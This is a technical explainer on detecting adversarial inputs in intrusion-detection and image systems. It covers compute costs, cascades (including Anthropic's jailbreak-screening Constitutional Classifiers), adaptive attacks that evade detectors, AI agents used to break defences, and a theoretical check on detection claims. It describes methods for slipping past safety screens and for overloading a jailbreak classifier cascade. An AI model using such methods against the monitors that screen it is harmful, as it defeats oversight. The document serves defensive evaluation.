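The method more often chooses options that have done well, but it still tries the others sometimes. Paya and colleagues chose it mainly to make the IDS harder for an attacker to learn. It can also reduce computation, because a request sent to one classifier doesn't have to go through the rest. Memory use falls much less, because any classifier may be needed next. The update also requires feedback on whether an answer was right, and for live traffic that may mean paying someone to check.

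### Making the data and training the models

Generating training data with strong attacks can take more computing time than any other part of the project. Wei and Liu measured how long each attack took to alter one CIFAR-10 image, but they don't name the hardware. The last column multiplies their average times by 50,000, assuming the images are processed one at a time.

| Attack | Seconds per image | 50,000 images |
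|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.021 | 18 minutes |
| PGD | 0.44 | 6 hours |
| CW, $L_2$ version | 5.8 | 3.3 days |
| CW, $L_\infty$ version | 235.5 | 136 days |
| CW, $L_0$ version | 355.4 | 206 days |

Processing images in batches or on several machines would shorten these times considerably, and flow records are much smaller than photographs. The differences between attacks are more informative than the totals. The $L_2$ version of CW took 275 times as long as FGSM, but a defender can't skip it, because the FGSM-trained screen in *TAD* was nearly useless against CW.

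#### Why adversarial training costs k+1 passes

Adversarial training repeats part of this work throughout training. An ordinary training step makes one gradient pass, which runs a batch forward through the model to measure the error, then works backward to find how each parameter affects it. PGD adds a pass for each of its $k$ attack steps, to find which change to the input raises the error, so each training step takes $k+1$ passes. FGSM takes one attack step and so doubles the computation, while ten-step PGD multiplies it by 11. The true factor is somewhat lower, because the attack steps don't need to calculate how the error depends on the parameters.

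*MorphStrata* (2026) reports times for FGSM and PGD on the same NVIDIA L4 graphics processor. It trains an ensemble of time-series models as part of a defence that changes the model in use. On the smallest of three datasets, the whole process for the standard ensemble took 9.5 minutes with FGSM and 41.5 with PGD. On the other two, it took 29.2 and 148.3 minutes, and 29.5 and 159.4 minutes. PGD took between 4.3 and 5.4 times as long as FGSM, while the rule predicts a ratio of 5.5 for ten-step PGD. The times also cover stages other than adversarial training, so they aren't an exact test of the rule.

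A common shortcut in intrusion detection is to attack a finished model once and reuse the altered examples for training. Over 30 rounds, training with ten-step PGD takes 330 gradient passes per example if the attack is rerun each round, but only 40 if it is run once. The saving helps explain why researchers use the shortcut.

#### Training and hardening the *TAD* screen

Without adversarial training against the screen itself, the networks in *TAD* take little computation to train. Suppose a defender has 50,000 clean records and an altered copy of each, and trains for the 30 rounds used in the paper. A gradient pass takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass, so training all nine sub-detectors takes about as much as screening 9 million flows, or nine days of traffic on a network with a million flows a day.

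Hardening the screen would take more computation than the $k+1$ rule suggests. The attack has to fool the IDS and the screen together, so every attack step runs through both. With ten steps, the multiplication counts above imply about 17 times the compute of ordinary training, rather than the 11 times given by the rule. This estimate assumes that the attack can follow gradients through the entire system.

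Testing can also take more computation than training the final screen. To test a screen on an unfamiliar attack, the designer has to train another version without that attack. Four attacks therefore require four more sets of sub-detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested 45 combinations of dataset, model and attack in their standard evaluation alone, and their main experiments took about 70 hours on data-centre graphics processors.

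#### Upkeep

A new version of the IDS can force the defender to repeat much of this work. The sub-detectors in *TAD* contain copies of the old IDS's layers and were trained on records altered to fool it. After an update, the defender would need to attack the new IDS, retrain the sub-detectors and recalibrate the threshold. Debicha's botnet screen uses only flow features, so it can keep running after an update, but the defender should still test it on flows that fool the new IDS.

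An ensemble built from existing models can be easier to maintain. Wei and Liu downloaded pretrained image classifiers and chose the group whose members disagreed most. Ten models can form 1,013 groups of two or more, but comparing the groups takes little computation because each model needs to run only once on the test images. Operators of an intrusion detection system may find no suitable public models for their traffic. They would then have to train and update every member themselves.

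### Cascades

A cascade reduces the average cost by running a cheap detector on every input and the expensive ensemble only on suspicious ones. If the cheap detector costs $c_1$, the ensemble costs $c_2$ and a share $e$ of inputs goes on to the ensemble, the mean cost is

$$c_1+e\,c_2.$$

If the first detector uses 1 unit of compute per input and sends 5% of inputs on to an ensemble that uses 10, the mean is $1+0.05\times10=1.5$ units per input, compared with 10 if the ensemble ran on everything. An input that goes through both stages uses 11 units and usually takes longer than it would with the ensemble alone.

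The first detector's threshold should be low. It doesn't reject anything, so flagging a clean input only adds some computation, whereas an adversarial input it misses never reaches the ensemble. If the first detector passes on 98% of adversarial inputs and the ensemble catches 93.4% of those, the cascade catches 91.5%.

The share of images that a cascade sends to its second stage can limit detection. The response-profile detector, for example, could calculate the original image's profile first and make the three copies only for suspicious images. If it made copies for 5% of clean images, the average time for a clean image would fall from 29.3 to about 13.7 milliseconds. But the closest tested version without copies caught only 86.6% of altered images at that threshold, so the cascade couldn't catch more than that. Making copies for more clean images would raise this limit, and at 20% the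 average time would still be only about 16 milliseconds.

The parallel sub-detectors in *TAD* would be poor choices for the first stage, because each can miss attacks on features it doesn't receive. A small detector that receives all the features would be safer.

#### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has published detailed overhead figures for a cascade that screens for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks differ from slightly altered images or flows, but the overhead is calculated the same way. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's reply as it appeared. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original system added 23% to the computation and refused 0.38% of queries in ordinary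 use.

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. An "exchange classifier" reads the reply together with the prompt.

| System | Added computation, relative to the previous generation | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
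| Final system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the two-stage cascade, a small model checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a model roughly three times as expensive. This system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Updating the expensive classifier and improving the software had already cut the cost by a factor of 3, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

The small model in the first stage then accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so the final system replaces it with a linear probe. The probe calculates a weighted sum of activations that the protected language model has already produced. In one example, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token, or piece of text, while a separate small language model needs about 8 billion.

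The reported savings are consistent with each other. Removing 77% of the cascade's 27.8% leaves 6.4%. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces the 6.4% to 3.5%, the figure in the table. If the rebuilt previous generation also added 23% to the language model's compute, the final system would add about 0.8%.

A cascade can save more compute on test data than in production. Cunningham and colleagues report a cascade that, on a collection of jailbreak attempts, used a hundredth of the compute needed to run the more compute-intensive classifier on every input. In production, the cascade sends 5.5% of traffic to that classifier, so it can reduce compute by a factor of at most about 18.

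The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.050% greatly overstates the improvement within the comparison, because the rebuilt previous generation refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system also refused more queries than the two-stage cascade, about 500 per million against 360. These figures count every refused query, so some of the refusals may have been correct. The 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside the normal service.

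### Slowing a cascade down on purpose

An attacker can remove a cascade's savings by sending inputs that always reach the expensive stage. In the earlier example, this raises the cost of each such input from an average of 1.5 units to 11. If the attacker supplies a share $a$ of all traffic, the mean cost becomes

$$1+10\,\big[0.05(1-a)+a\big].$$

The result is 2.45 units when the attacker sends 10% of the traffic and 6.25 when the attacker sends half.

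This attack should be easier than getting past the screen. The attacker only has to trigger the lightweight detector, and strange but harmless inputs may be enough. If the ensemble then correctly passes them, the attack raises no alarm. Ordinary users can have the same effect by accident. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a rise in chemistry questions could increase the computing load.

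The worst case of 11 units is only slightly more than the 10 units needed to run the ensemble on everything. The danger is mainly to an operator who bought only enough hardware for the average load. Suppose a network normally sends 50,000 of its million daily flows to an ensemble that can handle 100,000. An attacker can use up the spare capacity with 50,000 suspicious flows, which increase total traffic by only 5%. Any more would create a growing queue.

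When the first stage uses very little compute, escalating queries to the second stage increases total compute by a larger factor. If every query reached the second-stage classifier in Anthropic's final system, the system's compute use would rise by a factor of 14 to 18, depending on which published figures are used. The total would still be 50% to 64% of what the previous generation used, because the second-stage classifier now needs less compute.

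When the ensemble is at capacity, the operator must choose between passing and blocking inputs, as with a full review queue. Limiting each account's or device's share of the ensemble's time helps here too, although an attacker with many accounts can spread the load. Buying enough hardware to run the ensemble on all traffic removes the problem, and the cascade would still save electricity on ordinary days.

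## Testing whether the screen itself can be fooled

A screen is a model with a threshold, so an attacker can search for inputs that it misclassifies, just as with the protected classifier. For instance, the small intrusion detection system (IDS) from the adversarial-training example classifies a flow as malicious if $z=2x_1-x_2-0.5$ is above zero. The attack, limited to a change of 0.4 per feature, moved a malicious flow from $(1.0,\,0.5)$ to $(0.6,\,0.9)$, which the IDS classifies as benign.

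Suppose we add a screen that rejects any flow for which $x_2-0.5x_1$ exceeds 0.5. The altered flow scores 0.6, so the screen catches it, and the screen would look perfect if we tested it only with this attack. But an attacker who knows the screen's formula can stop at $(0.6,\,0.75)$, where $z$ is $-0.05$ and the screen's score is 0.45, so the flow passes both the classifier and the screen. This alteration is smaller than the one the screen caught, because the first attack used its whole allowance.

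The attackers in *TAD* and *Adv-Bot* never check whether a screen would flag their altered flows, so the detection figures in those papers don't apply to an attacker who does.

### Designing an adaptive test

A test against an adaptive attacker treats the screen and the classifier as one system:

1. State what the attacker knows. Full knowledge of the classifier, the sub-detectors, the fusion rule and the threshold is the best starting point, because a screen that survives this attacker should survive weaker ones too.
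2. Choose a false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold $\tau$ on clean data before the attack begins.
3. Limit the size of the change to $\varepsilon$ and, for network traffic, list the rules that a valid flow must obey.
4. For each test input, search for a change that fools the classifier and passes the screen.
5. Report the share of inputs for which the search succeeds, called the bypass rate.

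If $s$ is the screen's score and $\ell$ falls as the classifier approaches a wrong answer, the search in step 4 can minimise

$$\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;s(x+\delta)-\tau\big),\qquad D(x,\,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon.$$

The second term becomes zero once the score is below the threshold, so the search doesn't use its allowance to lower the score further. The number $\lambda$ balances the two aims, and a careful tester tries several values.

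The false-alarm rate has to stay fixed because a stricter threshold can make almost any screen look robust. In the example above, a threshold of 0.35 would stop every attack within the 0.4 limit, but it would also reject more clean flows. The size limit also matters because an attacker who can change the input without limit can replace it with a different one.

Papers also use different totals to calculate the bypass rate. If an attack fools the classifier on 60 of 100 inputs and 30 of those 60 pass the screen, the bypass rate is 30% of all inputs but 50% of those that fooled the classifier.

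A failed attack on the screen may only mean that the attack was poor. Some simple checks can expose this. An attack shouldn't succeed less often when it is given more steps or allowed to make larger changes to the input. If it still fails when it can change the input almost completely, it is probably broken.

### Three ensembles under attack

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They sampled 100 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 100 from CIFAR-10, and discarded those the classifier got wrong. They then attacked three ensembles with full knowledge of each, using versions of the CW attack. The table gives the average $L_2$ change their attacks needed, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

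| Ensemble | Dataset | No defence | Strongest part alone | Whole ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists and a generalist | MNIST | 1.38 | Not tested | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, any alarm | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Not given | 0.18 |

#### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying an image. It reached 99.74% accuracy in its designers' tests with FGSM and JSMA. The version that He and colleagues attacked simplifies images in two ways, by reducing the number of colour levels and by applying a median filter.

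Reducing the colour levels rounds each pixel value, which obstructs attacks that follow gradients because a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears. To get round this, He and colleagues ran the search on the classifier without the rounding, then rounded the image after each step and checked whether it still fooled the classifier. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image with the smallest change. Attacking the median filter required no such workaround, and on CIFAR-10 the filter gave no protection, since the attack needed a change of 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it.

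The attack on the whole screen followed gradients through the original and smoothed versions of each image together. On MNIST, it kept only images that scored below 0.3076, the threshold the screen's designers had found most accurate. It succeeded on every image in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The altered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.168 on average, which is less suspicious than the 0.225 average for the originals.

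The defence did force the attacker to change MNIST images more, raising the average change from 1.38 to 4.76. A change of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of the 784 pixels from black to white, which would probably be visible even if the digit remained readable, though He and colleagues call it very small. On CIFAR-10 the change is much smaller, at about 3 of 255 brightness levels if spread evenly over the image.

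The CIFAR-10 figures also show that these attacks were not the best possible. An image that passes the whole screen will nearly always fool the classifier after colour reduction as well, so the best attack on colour reduction alone should hardly need a larger change than the best attack on the whole screen. Yet the measured change was 0.945 for colour reduction alone and 0.601 for the whole screen. All the figures in the table are therefore upper limits on the change an attacker needs.

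#### Specialists and a generalist

The second ensemble has 21 classifiers for the ten digits. One generalist recognises all ten. Each digit also has two specialists, one trained on the digits that attacks most often confuse it with and the other trained on the rest. The ensemble's designers expected that an altered image couldn't fool all the relevant classifiers at once, so their disagreement would reveal the alteration.

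He et al. chose a wrong digit at random for each image and added up the errors of every classifier that could recognise that digit. Minimising this sum made all of them agree on the wrong digit for every image. The average change to an image was 2.50, which they describe as 81.2% more than without the ensemble.

That percentage probably overstates the protection. The 1.38 used for comparison appears to come from an attack that accepted any wrong digit, and making the classifier output one particular digit normally takes a larger change even with no defence. In 33 cases the random target was a digit often confused with the true one, and those needed an average change of only 1.86.

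#### Three detectors joined by any alarm

The third ensemble is the most like the screens in *TAD* and *Adv-Bot*. It combines three detectors that other researchers had published separately: a classifier trained on raw images, the activation detector by Metzen and colleagues, and a detector that estimates density in the network's last hidden layer. The ensemble rejects an image if any detector gives the image a probability above one half of being adversarial.

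The attack merges the screen into the classifier. Let $D_j(x)$ be the score of detector $j$, positive when it raises an alarm, and let $D(x)=\max_j D_j(x)$. The merged classifier $G$ keeps the original $N$ class scores $F(x)_i$ and adds one for "altered":

$$G(x)_{N+1}=\big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_i F(x)_i.$$

Suppose the classifier scores an image 4 for gibbon and 1 for panda, and the highest detector score is 0.5. The extra class scores $1.5\times4=6$, so $G$ outputs "altered". If the attacker lowers the highest detector score to $-0.5$, the extra class scores only 2, and $G$ outputs "gibbon". An ordinary attack on $G$ that targets gibbon therefore fools the classifier and all three detectors together.

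The three detectors raised the average change the attacker needed from 0.11 to 0.18. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.18 is less than one brightness level per value. The alarm threshold was set at a probability of one half, not calibrated to a false-alarm rate, so the result doesn't show how large a change a stricter screen would have required.

#### Whether transfer explains the failure

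He et al. suggest that the ensemble failed because images that fool one detector often fool the others. They made images to fool each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

| Images made to pass | Also pass raw-image detector | Also pass activation detector | Also pass density detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-image detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Activation detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
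| Density detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

The density detector adds so little because of transfer, since more than 90% of the images made to fool either of the other detectors also pass it. Transfer doesn't fully explain why the ensemble fails. Images made only for the raw-image detector would pass all three detectors at most 43% of the time, and images made only for the density detector at most 18%.

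The attacker can also aim at all three at once. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values to adjust, and each detector adds only one condition. The low miss rate estimated earlier, 1% for two independent sub-detectors that each miss 10% of altered inputs, doesn't protect against an adaptive attacker, who searches for the inputs that both miss.

### Defences that failed a second test

He and colleagues' study is one of many that have broken defences against adversarial examples. Earlier in 2017, Carlini and Wagner had got past ten detection methods. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists later studies that broke eight defences in 2018, thirteen in 2020 (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Tramèr and colleagues) and nine in 2022. In all, Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis found ineffective. These include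 robust classifiers as well as screens, but both can fail because their designers tested them with attacks that were too weak.

Ensembles have fared no better than other designs. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) attacked an ensemble that applies different transformations to the input and concluded that the ensemble couldn't provide the expected robustness.

#### Ensemble everything everywhere

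*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tests a classifier and shows in detail how an ensemble can seem stronger than it is. The classifier processes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network using a fusion rule called CrossMax. The rule first subtracts each layer's highest class score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer gave that class. Finally, it takes the third-highest resulting score for each class, so one layer with an extreme score can't decide the result.

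The original evaluation used AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks. Zhang and colleagues repeated that evaluation and then built a stronger attack in stages, allowing changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255. The table gives the percentage of images the defence still classified correctly. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
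| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also use more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Each figure comes from 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 61.8% to 11.3% is far too large to be chance. None of the techniques was new.

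Replacing the fusion rule, CrossMax, with a plain average improved the attack more than any other single change. CrossMax produces gradients that don't lead towards adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues attacked the averaged version, then used the resulting images against the real defence.

If a screen uses a majority vote, a small change to an input usually leaves every vote unchanged. A gradient attack then has no useful gradient, so it may fail even when the screen is easy to fool. The tester should instead attack the average of the sub-detectors' scores, which should avoid this problem, and then check whether the resulting inputs also fool the majority vote.

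A check of the original attack would have shown that it misses many adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer so that every input had an adversarial example close by, then ran the original evaluation code on it. The code found only 60% of these examples, so its results can't support a claim that few exist.

People who test a defence by attacking it can also make mistakes. The first version of the re-test allowed changes up to ten times larger than the stated limit, because each stage of the attack measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. One of the defence's designers found the error. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to check them against the original defence and data. A traffic test needs the same check, which should also confirm,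 for example, that packet counts are whole numbers and that byte totals add up.

### Leaving the attack to an AI agent

Each of these re-tests took expert work, which helps explain why so many defences were not re-tested. Carlini and colleagues tested whether language models could do that work. Their benchmark contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent reads a defence's code, writes an attack and runs it on 1,000 images. The defence counts as broken if accuracy falls below half its value on clean images.

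The agent had to get the defence running as a function from images to class probabilities, make that function differentiable, run FGSM, and then extend it to a PGD-type attack. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but few of the research implementations (the paper gives both 6 and 9 out of 51). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 13 exercises and 11 research implementations.

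Most of the failures are weak evidence of how strong the defences are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't break 40 of the research implementations, and with 20 of those it failed at the first stage, before it had made any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't contain.

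These results are a poor guide to what an agent can do now, because they date from March 2025, when models were much weaker. Even then, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A designer can afford that as a first test, but a screen that passes may have done so only because its code is hard for the agent to work with.

### Adaptive tests of newer detectors

Recent papers are more likely to include an adaptive attack from the start. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their verifier, the second network that checks the classifier's answers, with full knowledge of both networks. For each test, they kept 1,000 images that had fooled the classifier and measured how many the verifier accepted at a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

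| Bypass rate | CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ limit | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| AutoAttack, then PGD against the verifier | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| CW, $L_2$ limit | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |
| Best of four other detectors, $L_\infty$ limit | 98.0% | 97.0% | 99.7% |

The verifier is much better than the four simpler detectors, which rely on the classifier's confidence or activations. Each of these four let through about 97% or more of the attacks aimed at it. On CIFAR-10 the AUC of the confidence score fell to 2.7%, so an altered image almost always looked more normal than a clean one. A defender could flag images that look too normal, but the attacker could then aim for the middle of the normal range.

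Almost all of the verifier's advantage comes from training it against an attacker who targets it. Even with that training, 53.8% of successful $L_\infty$ attacks bypassed the verifier in one CIFAR-10 comparison by Vashagh and Razavi-Far. The rate rose to 99.8% when they removed the training.

The CW attack's bypass rate was about 95% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 37.6% on STL-10, and the size limit may explain the difference. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same $L_2$ limit of 3.0 on all three datasets. For a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image of 32 by 32 pixels, the largest change permitted under the $L_\infty$ limit has an $L_2$ size of about 1.7, so the CW limit was much looser. For a full-size STL-10 image of 96 by 96 pixels, the corresponding figure is 5.2, so the CW limit was tighter. The verifier took about four times as long on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the STL-10 images were larger.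 If so, the lower bypass rate doesn't show that the verifier is more robust on STL-10.

#### A warning sign in *GraphRectify*

The attacks on the transferable detector in *GraphRectify* also targeted the classifier and the detector together. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a detection accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold, but no detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The results for separate attacks raise doubts about the search. The detector's AUC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM, 0.874 against 20-step PGD, and 0.912 against a 100-step attack. More steps should help an attacker trying to evade the detector, but here they made the images easier to detect.

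One possible reason is that the attack's objective gives equal, fixed weight to fooling the classifier and fooling the detector. It rewards increasing the classifier's error even after the classifier has given a wrong answer, so a longer attack may use its extra steps for that. The FGSM figure may also include images that failed to fool the classifier and therefore look cleaner. Counting only the successful images and trying several weights would separate these explanations. Until then, the average AUC of 0.877 is probably too favourable to the detector.

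#### Evading a record of past queries

An attacker can also try to evade a detector that looks for repeated, similar queries. Lee and colleagues did this with Blacklight, which compares hashes of small windows of each image with those from earlier queries. They changed one random pixel in every window just enough to alter the window's hash, so that related queries no longer matched. Adding this step to an existing attack produced adversarial examples that Blacklight didn't flag.

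The detector's developers tested it with OARS, an adaptive method that first probes a detector to learn how much noise makes two queries look unrelated, then adds that much noise throughout the attack. On 20 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, neither of two attacks strengthened by OARS produced an adversarial example within 50,000 queries. Against Blacklight, another detector, both attacks also failed on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they succeeded for 35% and 55% of the images. With only 20 images per dataset, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

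This test covered only the first stage, which groups similar queries, and not the second, which checks for drift in the classifier's answers. The detector raises an alarm only when both stages are triggered, so an attacker can escape by evading either one. This makes the complete detector easier to evade than its first stage alone. An attacker might shuffle the order of the queries, or mix in harmless variations, so that the answers show no clear drift. Lee and colleagues don't report such an attack.

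### How far network traffic restricts the attacker

Most of this evidence comes from images, and there are two good arguments against extending it to network screens. The first, which Apruzzese and colleagues stress, is that altered traffic must remain valid and keep working. A bot can pad its messages or pause between them, but it can't fit its orders into fewer bytes than they need. It also can't change its byte counts without changing the rates that the IDS calculates from them. An attacker therefore can't edit traffic features independently, the way an image attack can edit thousands of pixels.

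The attacker controls so few features that there may be no flow that fools the IDS, passes the screen and still carries the bot's traffic. The screen would then be robust, which image screens have rarely been. But having few features also makes the attacker's search easy. Debicha's botnet attacker controls four features, and ten possible values for each give 10,000 combinations. An IDS and screen as large as the parallel ones in *TAD* need about 3.7 million multiplications per flow, so a processor that performs 10 billion a second could try every combination in about four seconds. This search needs no gradients and works equally well against votes and decision trees. In *CARE*, Zhang and colleagues cite a successful attack on a tree ensemble that used only the ensemble's decisions.

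The defender can run the same search. When a screen uses flow features, it is practical to try nearly every valid alteration of a sample of attacks. If none of them fools the screen, that is much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack on images. The test still depends on an accurate list of what the attacker can change.

The second reply, also from Apruzzese and colleagues, is that an attacker can seldom learn about an IDS by trial and error. This is a serious obstacle because a failed attempt may expose the attacker, whereas someone attacking a public image service can try again.

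Because adversarial examples can transfer between models, an attacker can experiment on a substitute model instead of the target. Debicha's botnet attacker did this, as did Zhang and colleagues before submitting their images to commercial services. An attacker who suspects a screen could also build a substitute screen, search for flows that pass both it and the substitute classifier, and send only those.

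The rate at which such flows would pass the real screen is unknown. He and colleagues measured transfer rates between image detectors ranging from 18% to 96%, which is too wide a range to give a useful estimate. If the rate for an IDS and its screen together were 40%, one organisation would stop the attack 60% of the time, which is worth having. But an attacker who tried the same method on ten organisations with independent defences would have a 99% chance of getting into at least one.

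Neither *TAD* nor *Adv-Bot* includes this attack, but Debicha's experiment, which gives the attacker and the defender separate halves of the data, is close to it. The missing steps are to train a second screen on the attacker's half, search for valid flows that pass both of the attacker's models, and count how many also pass the defender's IDS and screen at a fixed false-alarm rate.

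## Checking a detection claim against what theory allows

Even if an attack on a screen fails, a better one might succeed. Theory provides a way to check a detection claim without attacking the screen. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that if a screen and classifier together are robust to changes of size $\varepsilon$, then there exists a classifier that is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$ without a screen. Robust classifiers have been very hard to build, so if a screen's claimed robustness implies a classifier far more robust than any yet published, its designers probably tested it with weak attacks.

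The proof also limits the common claim that detecting an altered input is easier than classifying it correctly. Detection can be easier by at most a factor of two in the size of the change, though it may also take less computing time.

### From a screen to a classifier

Treat the screen and the protected classifier as one system $F$, which returns either a label or "reject". The system is robust on an input $x$ with true label $y$ if

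$$F(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad F(\hat x)\in\{y,\ \text{reject}\}\ \text{ for every }\hat x\text{ with }D(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon.$$

The first condition prevents a system from qualifying by rejecting everything. Tramèr builds a new classifier from $F$ as follows:

1. Run $F$ on the incoming input $\hat x$. If $F$ gives a label, return it.
2. If $F$ rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $F$ accepts.
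3. Return the label of the accepted input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose $F$ is robust on $x$, and an attacker changes $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to get $\hat x$. If $F$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct by the second condition. If $F$ rejects $\hat x$, the search must find something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $F$ accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$ first, but

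$$D(x,x')\le D(x,\hat x)+D(\hat x,x')\le \varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon.$$

The second condition therefore covers $x'$ too, and since $F$ didn't reject $x'$, its label must be $y$.

For example, suppose a system is robust on a panda photograph to changes of up to 8 brightness levels per value. An attacker changes the photograph by 4 levels, and the screen rejects it. Any accepted image within 4 levels of the altered one is within 8 levels of the original, so the system must label it a panda.

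Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in each group of three but correct only one, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111.

The search makes the new classifier impractical for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each can take up to 9 levels within 4 of its current one, so there are up to $9^{3072}$ images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

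### From a classifier to a screen

The reverse construction starts with a classifier $C$ that is robust to changes of size $\varepsilon/2$. It runs $C$ on the incoming input, then searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of that input for another that $C$ labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects the incoming input. Otherwise, it returns $C$'s label.

If $C$ is robust on a clean input, $C$ gives every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of it the same label, so the system accepts the clean input. Now suppose an attacker changes that input by up to $\varepsilon$ and $C$ mislabels the result. The midpoint between the original and the altered input lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. Because $C$ is robust around the original, it labels the midpoint correctly. The search around the altered input therefore finds two different labels, and the system rejects the altered input.

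Unlike the first construction, this one rejects clean inputs on which $C$ isn't robust, so its accuracy on clean data falls to the robust accuracy of $C$. It also requires a midpoint, which may not exist when $D$ counts changed features. For example, if two flow records differ in three features, no record is within 1.5 changes of both.

### Halving the radius

A designer can turn the first construction into a check on a published claim:

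1. Find the largest change $\varepsilon$ that the claim covers.
2. Calculate the share of inputs on which the whole system is robust.
3. Look up the best published robust accuracy on the same data for changes of size $\varepsilon/2$.
4. If the claimed share is much higher, suspect the tests.

Few papers report the share needed for step 2, but other figures give a lower limit:

$$\text{robust share}\ \ge\ 1-(f+m+e),$$

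where $f$ is the false-alarm rate, $m$ the share of altered inputs the screen misses, and $e$ the classifier's error rate on clean inputs. The true share may be higher, because the formula counts an input twice if it causes two kinds of error. An AUC can't replace $f$ and $m$, which have to come from one threshold.

Tramèr applies this to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, it missed at most 19% of adaptive attacks with an $L_2$ limit of 4, at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The classifier's error rate was 5%, so the detector and classifier together were robust on at least $1-(0.20+0.19+0.05)=56\%$ of inputs. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy against changes of $L_2$ size 2. The best one Tramèr knew of reached only 10%.

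The same detector's results on handwritten digits covered changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance between a digit image and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes this large can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should reject.

#### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr checked 14 detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best available. The table shows some of the kinds of detector discussed earlier.

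| Detector | Data | Claimed size $\varepsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$ | Best classifier at $\varepsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 4.2 ($L_2$) | At least 99% | 72% |
| Density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 ($L_2$) | At least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 ($L_\infty$) | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 ($L_2$) | At least 67% | 54% |

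The 12 cases aren't equally suspicious. One implied an accuracy of 7% when the best classifier had 5%, a small gap that a future classifier could easily close. Another is more suspicious because it implied 76% when the best classifier had 30%.

Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. This is fair if the designers claimed general robustness, but the theorem can't contradict a claim limited to catching attackers who don't know about the detector.

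#### Is a slow classifier really surprising?

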